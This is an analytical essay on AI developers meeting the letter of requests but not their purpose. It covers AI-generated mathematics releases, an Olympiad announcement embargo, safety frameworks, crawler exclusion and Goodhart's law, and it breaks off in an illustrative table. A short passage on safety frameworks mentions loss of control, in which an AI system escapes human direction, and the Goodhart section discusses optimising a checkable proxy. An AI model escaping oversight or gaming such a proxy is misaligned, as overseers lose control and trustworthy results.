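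It is unclear whether $5 million amounts to "significant support". If OpenAI spent between $100 and $1,000 on each of the 4,000 attempts, the whole search would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than the pledge. But $5 million divided among 372 results is about $13,400 each, enough to pay a junior researcher for a few months at most. Some of these papers are well over a hundred pages long, and the money is also supposed to cover other AI-generated work.

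OpenAI complied selectively. None of the 372 results met all of AGMAI's requests to the letter, because OpenAI put the papers in its own repository. The table also shows hardly any evidence that OpenAI followed the wording of a request while defeating its immediate aim. It largely served the aims of the requests it mostly followed, such as the one for a count of failures, and the aims it missed were usually those of requests whose wording it had ignored. Formalisation comes closest to an exception, because OpenAI could add Lean proofs indefinitely without improving anyone's understanding, but it had formalised fewer than half of the results.

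AGMAI does not appear to have published an assessment of the release. In September it had said that it has no power over any AI company's decisions and that each company is responsible for its own. OpenAI accurately stated that it had "drawn on" the group's recommendations, but that does not mean AGMAI approved the release.

### Later releases by OpenAI and others

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries and tried a different procedure. The first proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread, and thereby also settled the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The second disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. The third, in physics, proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, exists as a mathematically well-defined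 theory.

This time OpenAI contacted outside experts before the announcement and asked them to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups of colleagues to understand the results. According to Pearl, the model had in many cases built on these experts' work. The experts could also influence how OpenAI released each result. The physicists asked OpenAI to hold back the model's text so that they could write up the work themselves, and it agreed. The company said it did not "seek academic credit" for what its internal models discover.

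The new procedure addresses some of the earlier objections. If the physicists write a paper that they understand and take responsibility for, they will restore the custom that AGMAI wanted to preserve wherever possible. The arrangement fits less well with AGMAI's principle that the development of understanding must remain community-led, because OpenAI chose the shepherds. The company admitted that this "creates asymmetry of information", since some people see the results before others. An open call for volunteers would have been fairer, but it would also have alerted the whole field to the results before anyone had examined them.

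OpenAI now described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which the academic community would convert into understanding. That is an accurate description of a proof nobody has read, but AGMAI had asked companies to turn such material into conventional papers before handing it over, and the phrase suggests that others should do that work. OpenAI again put some of the material in its own GitHub repository, so it had still not met the request for an independent repository.

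AGMAI addressed its recommendations to every AI company. In November, a result from one of OpenAI's competitors came closer to fully meeting one of the requests without serving its wider purpose. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Riemann hypothesis. The work took about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that members of the Lean and Mathlib communities independently compiled and compared the code, and that the whole proof passed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to DeepTech, people had not yet had time to work out why the result is true.

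This release went much further on formalisation than OpenAI's in October. The proof is complete, and outsiders checked it quickly. But mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years largely because they expected to learn something from it, and DeepTech describes this one as a huge proof consisting only of Lean code. AGMAI had also asked for a readable paper with a friendly introduction, so judged against the whole AGMAI document, a release without one is another case of selective compliance. After only a few weeks, though, it is far too early to say that nobody will understand the proof.

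Other November announcements raise the question less sharply. Axiom Math formalised several bodies of existing mathematics, including a well-known online textbook, which already had human authors. Physical Superintelligence, another startup, announced a proof of Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's 2009 conjecture about quantum computing, and Quanta Magazine reports that Aaronson had mixed feelings about it. Several companies were producing such results, so full compliance by OpenAI alone would not have removed mathematicians' worries.

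### Results that nobody understands

Despite the size of the October release, the evidence on whether mathematicians understand AI results is mixed. They understood some within days. After the August announcement, Andreas Thom, a co-author of the two earlier papers on soficity, explained the new proof on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. He called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The proof used ideas that specialists already knew, which is also why the missing credit annoyed them.

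Number theorists also made some progress with the result about the zeta function. Leech and colleagues describe the 199-page paper as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and they point to later work that builds on it. But mathematicians need only a theorem's statement to use it, so they can cite this result and derive new facts about prime numbers without reading the proof. The same is true of many theorems that humans have proved.

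Another paper shows how unread results can build on each other. It addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The model proved in 62 pages that no such method exists. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so understanding the answer means reading at least three new papers. Fournier-Facio and Thom could recognise the ingredients of the soficity proof from the existing literature, but some of the ingredients of this proof were released along with it.

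Mathematicians already had a proof that no human had fully understood, according to Quanta Magazine: the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages and is one of the proofs that Axiom formalised. But many people had each understood the part they wrote, and a puzzled reader could ask them about it, whereas there is nobody like that to ask about the 17 million lines of Lean.

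Whether the feared outcome has happened depends on which results one considers. By late November there were certainly correct proofs that no one understood, but there had been very little time for anyone to try.

### Who does the checking

The evidence that companies have passed work on to mathematicians is much better. In August, after OpenAI had made its announcement, unpaid specialists did the literature search that the company should have done. In October, more than half of the results arrived without a complete formal proof, so anyone who wanted to rely on one of these had to read it or wait. The formal statements needed checking too. AHM called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". No journal has enough referees for a batch that large.

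OpenAI's later changes fund some of this work and organise it better, but the company still leaves the work to others. A shepherd who spends the winter on one of the October proofs is still working on a problem that OpenAI chose. AGMAI accepted part of this burden when it advised companies to release results before anyone had understood them, but it had not accepted work that a model could have done beforehand, such as tracing earlier ideas and rewriting confusing passages.

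### Lost attribution

The clearest cases of lost attribution come from August, before AGMAI existed. OpenAI's later promise to improve its citations suggests the problem persisted in October, though it doesn't show how common it was. The 722 papers cover most areas of mathematics, so some specialists may need months to notice that an idea in them was theirs.

OpenAI's announcement of 26 October that it would give up academic credit means that it won't compete with mathematicians for recognition, but it doesn't address whether their earlier work is cited. It does nothing for someone like Miller, who wanted a citation to a 2016 paper and would have been no better off if OpenAI had disclaimed credit for the new result. If anything, a proof needs more careful citations when it has no author who cares about their reputation, because nobody will be embarrassed when a colleague finds one missing.

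People still working on a problem can lose out in another way. DeepTech reports that an Italian mathematician who had studied the Riemann hypothesis independently for almost 12 years hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript around the time of Alpöge's announcement. Citations could not have helped, because the company had nothing to cite until the manuscript appeared.

### Discouraged students

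*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) provides the best evidence about young mathematicians. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, all at MIT, collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate. Of the respondents, 69.9% said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

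Some headlines presented this as 70% thinking of quitting. The question was about a change in probability, so the 69.9% would include someone who went from 95% to 90% as well as someone who had already applied for a job outside research. But other answers also suggest that AI is discouraging young mathematicians. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% of respondents expected it to become harder to get an academic post, and according to DeepTech, more than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress had made them less motivated to do research.

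The sample may also be unrepresentative. Brandenberger and colleagues asked people they knew at other universities to circulate the survey, which then spread through conference chats and word of mouth. Students worried about AI probably had more reason to fill it in. Brandenberger and colleagues call the result an "informal temperature check" and warn against broad statements about what mathematicians believe. They are right to be careful, but if only a small minority of mathematicians held this view, the bias would have to be very large to produce 69.9%.

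The survey's timing is a more serious problem. Almost all the responses came in before the mass release of 6 October, so the survey cannot show how the release affected anyone's plans. Many probably came in even before AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September. The survey also cannot show that OpenAI's failure to follow those recommendations discouraged students, because most of them were discouraged before OpenAI had the chance to follow or ignore them. It does show that the harm mathematicians feared was already under way.

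The respondents' comments suggest why. Several feared that universities would use AI as a reason to hire fewer mathematicians, and one compared the price of a professor's AI subscription with the cost of a postdoc. Another suspected that any one person's contribution would soon count for little, and was struggling to keep up research and seminars. A third respondent worried most that hiring committees would not change their criteria and jobs would therefore go to people who could afford the strongest models. Of the respondents who used a subscription, 62% paid for it themselves. DeepTech reports that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on ChatGPT Pro.

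Better release practices would do little about most of these worries. If OpenAI had published every prompt and formalised every proof, the model would have been just as capable, and a university that wanted to save money could have drawn the same conclusion. As with the falling branch in the park example, many of these students were harmed by something that release practices don't control.

A few comments concern how companies release results. One respondent, who had not changed plans but saw others losing heart, thought mathematicians should refuse AI companies' proofs until the companies had improved the writing and cited the relevant techniques. The respondent suggested that the companies could hire a team of editors, which would create jobs and ensure that somebody read the papers. The same person wanted supervisors to keep giving doctoral students small problems that ChatGPT could solve,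 because a tedious calculation of that kind had led to the respondent's own first paper and to a mentor who helped throughout the PhD.

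## Has the same happened with other requests to AI developers?

OpenAI's mathematics releases are a poor example of following requests to the letter, because the company left so many requests unmet. AI developers' responses to three other requests come closer, in different ways. The organisers of a school competition asked companies to delay an announcement, governments asked them to publish safety policies, and publishers asked them to keep their crawlers off certain websites.

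### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six hard problems. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI tested its model independently and announced its result on Saturday 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony and two days before Google announced its own.

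The organisers had asked for some delay, but accounts differ on how long a delay they wanted and which companies they asked. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company spoke to an IMO board member before it published anything, and that the board member asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, "a request we happily honored". He said that OpenAI made its announcement at about 6 p.m. local time, after the ceremony had ended, and that nobody had asked for a later date. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* presents this account alongside a statement by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, that the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved.

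*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes a statement from Harmonic, a startup that also took part, that the Board had asked it and "the other leading AI companies that participated" to wait until 28 July, nine days after the ceremony. Mikhail Samin, who publicly criticised OpenAI, said that the IMO and the companies cooperating with it had agreed on the 28 July date in meetings on 16 July.

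OpenAI was not at those meetings. About two months earlier it had declined an invitation to a version of the contest with proofs written in Lean, and Brown said that nobody had approached it about a version in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes someone involved who thought OpenAI could have joined the discussions simply by getting in touch. On this view, the company had chosen, "by default or otherwise", not to learn the ground rules.

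Most of these accounts could be true together. The Board may have agreed on a date of 28 July with the participating companies, while a member whom OpenAI contacted at the last minute mentioned only the ceremony. Harmonic's wording covers companies "that participated", and OpenAI hadn't. Hassabis's phrase "all AI labs" is harder to reconcile with Brown's account, unless the Board intended its request for every lab but never delivered it to OpenAI.

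OpenAI probably did not publish before the ceremony. That harsher claim comes from a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, who was passing on a friend's report. A volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that one company announced within an hour of the students receiving their medals, which fits Brown's timing better. The grader was disappointed by the companies' conduct and had no reason to protect them.

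No one disputes that the organisers mainly wanted to put the children first. Oliver Nash, who had worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, recalled in *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, that his team had promised to share nothing until the competition was over. He wrote that it was "a kids event" and that the children's achievements should come before corporate interests. Brown gave the same reason for waiting until the ceremony had ended.

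The grader thought an hour was far too short and described what followed. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Competitors rushed out their own announcements. The press then focused its Olympiad coverage on the models, when it would otherwise probably have focused on the students.

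*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* is more lenient about the publicity. It supposes that the AI results brought the students more attention overall, though it still calls OpenAI's conduct a meaningful failure to honour the competition. The publicity may or may not have helped the students, but the results would also have made headlines if announced on 28 July, and by then the students would have had nine days to themselves.

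Hassabis also describes independent verification as an aim of the request. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, whereas Google DeepMind (2025) had IMO coordinators mark its solutions by the criteria they used for students. The grader objected to companies calling results "officially graded" when they had consulted only a couple of individual coordinators. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's score, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that he also said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used. So by waiting, Google had its answers checked, but not how its model had produced them.

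If Brown is right, this is close to a true case. OpenAI complied with the only request it received, but within the hour it was competing for the attention that the organisers wanted the students to have. The ceremony was a poor proxy for the celebration, which had barely begun when the ceremony ended. However, the organisers do not seem to have published their request, so its wording is known only from the recollections of people with a stake in the argument. If somebody did tell OpenAI about 28 July, then OpenAI plainly breached the request.

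Google didn't wait until 28 July either. Hassabis said the company had received permission to publish earlier, while *OpenAI jumps gun* reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted the change of plan. Harmonic kept to the original date. In the Lean forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), members proposed to stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies reported, out of respect for the students. Less than a day later, after Google's announcement, somebody in the thread asked whether it was "safe to declare the embargo over".

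The committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest in programming, discussed the "immense backlash" as a cautionary tale, according to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025). The next mathematical Olympiad went more smoothly in at least one respect. It closed in Shanghai on 20 July 2026 (任, 2026, *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行*), and the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote did not announce their results until two days later. RedNote said that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, according to NDTV. Its model was the first AI model to earn a perfect score (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

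### Safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies voluntarily pledged to governments that each would publish a *safety framework*, a document on how it would assess and limit severe risks from its models. The wording also required the companies to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

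Twelve companies published frameworks after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what those frameworks commit the companies to do. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored every framework on every criterion and published the passages and reasoning behind each score.

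Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 51%.

These figures are less damning than they look, because nobody at Seoul promised to satisfy SaferAI's 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored the promises in the companies' documents, not the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly.

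A composite of the companies' best practices scored only 28% on risk analysis, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well. On governance, the same composite scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Immature science can't explain that gap, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

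Three other gaps relate directly to the Seoul pledges. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. Measures against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, were mainly plans for research. Many companies also reserved discretion over important steps, writing that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", often without making clear who had the final decision. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may be sensible when the technology is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders little to check.

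The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updates the record to July 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind down to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute found that five companies, including the top three and xAI, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it judged that these had "weak teeth", since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear lines of authority.

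Those deadlines came from laws that made parts of the voluntary pledge mandatory. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including for models they use only internally. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, who can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

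California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one company promises an outside audit before every release, and a rival promises to consider one "where appropriate". If both skip the audit, only the first company has clearly risked a fine.

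One of the two companies broke its promise by skipping an audit it had committed to. Its rival did what its framework required, but the framework required very little. Critics often treat these as the same problem, though a broken promise calls for enforcement and a weak framework calls for a better text.

Both kinds of failure occurred after the Seoul summit. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the pledge but plainly breached it. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the company had no published framework. DeepSeek had no published framework either, but it had never signed.

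Changes to existing promises are harder to classify. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

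This position has some force, since a pause by one company may hand the lead to a less careful one, and a company that revises its framework before reaching the threshold hasn't violated it. But the Seoul pledge not to build a model with intolerable risks contained no exception for competition, so a company can comply with its new framework and still be in tension with the pledge. Stelling and colleagues add that without published logs of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell an adaptation from a retreat.

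Outsiders also see little of what happens inside the companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which rarely reveal whether a developer's safety claims are accurate. They propose that independent auditors examine confidential records, as financial auditors do. Until that happens, a company may follow better practices than its framework suggests, or break the promises in it, without outsiders knowing.

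The frameworks are an imperfect test case. Publishing them satisfied part of the pledge's wording, but thresholds that rely on undefined adjectives arguably don't satisfy the rest. The pledge's purpose of keeping severe risks within limits was clear enough. It is much less clear whether the frameworks have failed at this, because a company may act more cautiously than its framework requires.

### Requests not to be crawled

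Publishers have a much older way of asking machines to stay away, which is to place a plain text file called robots.txt at the root of a website. A *crawler* is a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links, and a compliant one reads this file before fetching anything else. The file contains groups of rules, each labeled with the crawler it applies to. To exclude GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, a publisher writes one line naming GPTBot and another disallowing the path "/", which covers the whole site. A compliant crawler follows the group that names it. If no group does, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, it may fetch everything.

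The file works only because the people who run crawlers choose to follow its rules. According to the technical standard that describes it, those rules do not authorise or deny access.

Robots.txt lets sites restrict particular crawlers but not particular uses of their content because, when Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, site owners mainly wanted to stop robots from overloading their servers or crawling useless pages. Keeping robots away solved those problems. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot today usually cares less about the visit than about how its articles are used afterwards, which the traditional rules cannot express.

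A developer can therefore keep its training crawler off a site while the site's content reaches its products by other routes.

- **Search.** OpenAI uses a separate crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's search results. A rule that names only GPTBot does not affect it.
- **Fetching for a user.** When somebody asks ChatGPT about a web page, an agent called ChatGPT-User may retrieve it. OpenAI's documentation for site owners explains that robots.txt rules may not apply, because a person started the request.
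- **Datasets from third parties.** Common Crawl, a nonprofit, archives billions of pages with its own crawler, CCBot. OpenAI drew most of GPT-3's training text from a filtered version of that archive. A site that excludes GPTBot but forgets CCBot can still end up in somebody's training data, as can any page that a crawler copied before the rule existed.

Authors are in a weaker position than publishers. The file applies only to the site that hosts it, so a journalist whose article appears on a dozen other sites cannot ask crawlers to avoid those copies.

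OpenAI replies that separate crawler names give publishers a choice. A newspaper that wants readers to find it through ChatGPT's search, but doesn't want to contribute to the next model, can admit one crawler and block the other. For that newspaper, the search crawler's visit does not defeat the norm's purpose. The defence of user-triggered fetching is that it resembles a browser, which also retrieves pages at a person's request and has never consulted robots.txt. The analogy is weaker when the person reads only the AI system's summary, because the publisher loses a visit that a browser would have delivered. The exemption is also avoidable, since Anthropic says that its own user-triggered agent honours the file.

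Google is the clearest case. In 2023 it introduced Google-Extended, a name that publishers can put in robots.txt to stop Google from training its Gemini models on their pages. At an antitrust trial in May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, confirmed that the company's search division could still train its AI on pages whose publishers had opted out this way. Google replied that Google-Extended had never covered Search, and that publishers could control their appearance in Search through the ordinary robots.txt rules. Both statements were accurate, but a publisher who used those rules to block Google's main crawler would also lose its normal search listing, which few could do without.

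Outright evasion is different from following a request's wording while defeating its purpose. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new, unlisted websites whose robots.txt files excluded all robots, and had blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When it asked Perplexity's service about the sites, it got detailed answers. Cloudflare said the requests to these sites came from software that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its network addresses. Perplexity denied wrongdoing, arguing that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and had confused an assistant acting for a user with a crawler.

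Whether robots.txt applies to such an assistant is a borderline question, and a company could openly take the narrow view. If Cloudflare was right about the disguise, that is much harder to defend as an interpretation. McBarnet distinguishes avoiders, who disclose what they do, from evaders, who hide it. Google's conduct was avoidance in this sense, while the conduct Cloudflare alleged would be evasion.

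Newer standards let publishers name the uses they object to. In 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, began drafting a common vocabulary for preferences about AI. That September, Cloudflare introduced "content signals" for robots.txt, which distinguish between ordinary search, feeding a page to a model to answer a question, and training. A publisher can allow search and refuse the other two. Really Simple Licensing, launched the same month by a coalition including Reddit and Yahoo, lets publishers attach licence terms and prices.

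Some publishers already state a reservation on each page. The South China Morning Post's web page for Chen's article about RedNote contains a hidden tag that reserves the right to "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of writing, and links to the newspaper's terms. Another tag allows search engines to show a large preview image. With both tags, the newspaper can ask search engines to send readers and ask developers not to mine the text, a combination the traditional format cannot express. Under EU copyright law, such a machine-readable reservation can have legal force. Elsewhere it may be only a request, and a developer who gets the article from a dataset without the tags may never see it.

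### Which case fits best

The crawling requests fit the test best where a developer has obeyed the file. Server logs show whether its crawler stayed away, and in Google's case a witness confirmed that the company could still train AI on the content. The purpose is harder to identify, because a rule disallowing "/" gives no reason, and publishers may want payment, traffic, control or a lighter load on their servers. Google-Extended largely removes that doubt, because its only function is to refuse certain uses in AI. But Google defined those uses, so a publisher could not use Google-Extended to refuse any others.

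The Olympiad comes second. The purpose of its request is clearer than that of any robots.txt file, and the companies' announcements are public, but the finding of compliance depends on a private conversation that only OpenAI has described in detail.

Safety frameworks fit the pattern least well, because several companies left part of the Seoul pledge unmet and nobody can yet say whether the frameworks have failed to contain severe risks. They would fit better if their only purpose were to let outsiders hold companies to their commitments. A company can meet a duty to publish a framework by writing that it "may consider" a pause, but nobody could then show that it broke its word.

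## Why do norms name a proxy, and when does the proxy fail?

At the Seoul summit, governments wanted AI companies to keep severe risks within limits, and they asked the companies to publish a document, among other things. Anyone can check whether a document exists, but there is no agreed way to measure how well a company controls a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

Understanding is also hard to verify in mathematics. A mathematician writing in Boston Review found the word "understand" in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from one department in a single year. But if a funder later asked the ten applicants whether they had understood something, all ten would presumably say yes. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, calls the subject's true value "ill-defined and intangible" and thinks this is why the profession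 judges people by their theorems. A theorem is much easier to judge, since somebody has either proved it or not.

The people who write a norm also have to agree with one another. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people in legal disputes who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a particular result and on narrow reasons for it. A drafting committee can likewise turn to something specific when its members disagree about an abstraction. AGMAI's nine members could all ask for an independent repository without settling how many people have to understand a proof, or how well. The Leiden group is a partial counterexample, because it agreed on five broad values and asked companies for almost nothing specific. Its members might have found it harder to agree on how much progress to give up for the sake of understanding.

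When a request can be checked, people can also report the results. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran on the 17 million lines of Lean that Levent Alpöge released in November. Within a day, all 175,187 files had compiled and a second, independently written checker had found no errors. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks. He could not publish a similar log showing that people understood the proof. His readable guide, a 265-page draft, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

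### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it to control what happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal, G, but can see only a measure, M, and so selects whatever scores well on M.

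In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so high scorers tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose merit and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. A candidate who scores 10 will then have, on average, 5 points of merit and 5 of luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Such a team would probably still beat one chosen at random. A regulator who knows how noisy a measure is can discount the scores accordingly.

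Theorems were always a noisy measure of a mathematician's work. Bessis thinks his best work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. But his reputation rests on a conjecture he proved using one of them.

*Extremal* Goodhart is harder to foresee, because the measure works well until it reaches a range that nobody has observed. An instrument may read wind speeds accurately in ordinary weather but too low in a hurricane. Someone who has learned to predict damage from its readings will then underestimate the hurricane's damage, when the prediction matters most. Mathematicians learned to associate proofs with understanding by reading proofs that people had written, and 17 million lines of Lean are far outside that range.

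*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes how the measure relates to the goal. If a teacher simply raises every pupil's grade, the pupils learn nothing from it, and the grades no longer show who has learned what. This can happen without dishonesty or even ignorance. A company that builds enough windmills in a windy place will slow the wind there, so its earlier wind measurements will no longer predict how much power it can produce.

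*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different aims. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The financial firms McBarnet describes did something similar with the tax rules when they paid bonuses in fine wine.

An AI company can give a disappointing response without being adversarial. Even a company with sincere staff can run a model until Lean accepts a proof, which raises the measure without anyone having to understand anything. If mathematicians blamed this on bad faith, they would look for a more trustworthy company, which could do the same.

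Aiming at a poor measure of a goal may only waste effort, or it may do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common very large differences between the measure and the goal are (the tail of the distribution of differences). If very large differences are common enough, the highest scores may mostly reflect them, and pushing the measure higher can lead to worse results on the goal.

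Meeting a proxy can also do damage by removing people's reason to pursue the goal. In early 2026 a startup called Math Inc produced 200,000 lines of Lean verifying Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The community around Mathlib already had a multiyear project to formalise the same work. According to Bessis, the startup used that project's insights, went silent and then announced a finished proof that nobody could easily read or reuse. Anyone who tidied it up would get no credit. Patrick Massot, an expert in formalisation, advised young people to choose projects "less likely to be destroyed". A readable formal version was meant to make the theorems more accessible, and Math Inc's success made such a version less likely.

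### Rewarding the measurable task

A reward for one task can draw effort away from another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favor of the basic skills tested. In 1989, one teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes the test answers.

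Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model concerns a builder renovating a house. The owner wants the builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to be careful and courteous, which isn't.

1. The builder has one supply of attention to divide between speed and care. An hour spent on either is equally tiring.
2. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours without extra pay, and will divide them as the owner wishes. On a fixed wage, the owner therefore gets some speed and some care.
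3. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns money and an hour spent on care earns none. The builder moves every hour to speed.
4. A job done without any care is worthless to the owner, so the bonus has made the owner worse off.

The best contract of this kind therefore pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even though finishing on time is valuable and measurable. The assumptions are extreme, since most builders have a reputation to protect and a careless renovation is usually worth something. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive a more general formula, which they apply to the teachers. If tests measure basic skills and nothing measures higher-order thinking, the best rate of bonus for basic skills is

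a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each kind of teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the size of the errors in the test. The most important term, C₁₂, is how effort on one task affects the difficulty of the other. It is positive if the tasks compete, and the best bonus then shrinks, sometimes below zero. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger, because it encourages both.

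Before AI, proving a theorem and understanding it were complements in this sense. Studying a problem made it easier to solve, so universities that rewarded theorems also encouraged understanding. When a model does the proving, a company gains little by having its staff study the problem, so C₁₂ moves towards zero and a reward for proofs encourages only proofs. C₁₂ becomes positive if staff produce more results in the time they might have spent studying the ones they have.

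Some evidence from business fits the model. Franchisees of fast-food chains paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of the chains' own restaurants typically received no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee has a stake in the restaurant's long-term value, but a manager on commission might neglect it to increase this month's sales. This is a weak test of the theory, since other explanations could fit the same pattern.

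The model applies less neatly to AI companies. AGMAI doesn't pay them a wage, so their rewards are publicity and being able to say they complied. They are also not willing to divide their effort however AGMAI prefers. Mathematicians are more like the contented builder, because many study proofs for pleasure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. AGMAI's plan partly does this, since companies formalise the proofs and mathematicians on grants try to understand them.

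The theory even partly supports the request to stop testing advanced problems. When an employer can't measure the work it values, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend tighter restrictions on activities that compete with that work.

### An invented example of falling costs

In this invented example, ten mathematicians each have 1,000 hours a year for research. A proof takes 500 hours, with 400 spent understanding the problem and 100 writing out and checking the argument. Their norm is to "publish a checked proof". Together they publish 20 proofs a year, and at least one person understands each proof.

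Then a company builds a model that produces a checked proof in three hours. It runs the model for 6,000 hours, a little over eight months, and publishes 2,000 proofs. How many of them people understand now depends on what the mathematicians do. If they spend all their research time on the model's proofs, at 400 hours each, they will understand 25 in a year. If a finished proof is easier to learn from than an open problem and takes only 100 hours, they will understand 100.

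| Situation | Checked proofs published | Proofs somebody understands | Proofs published for each one understood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematicians produce the proofs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
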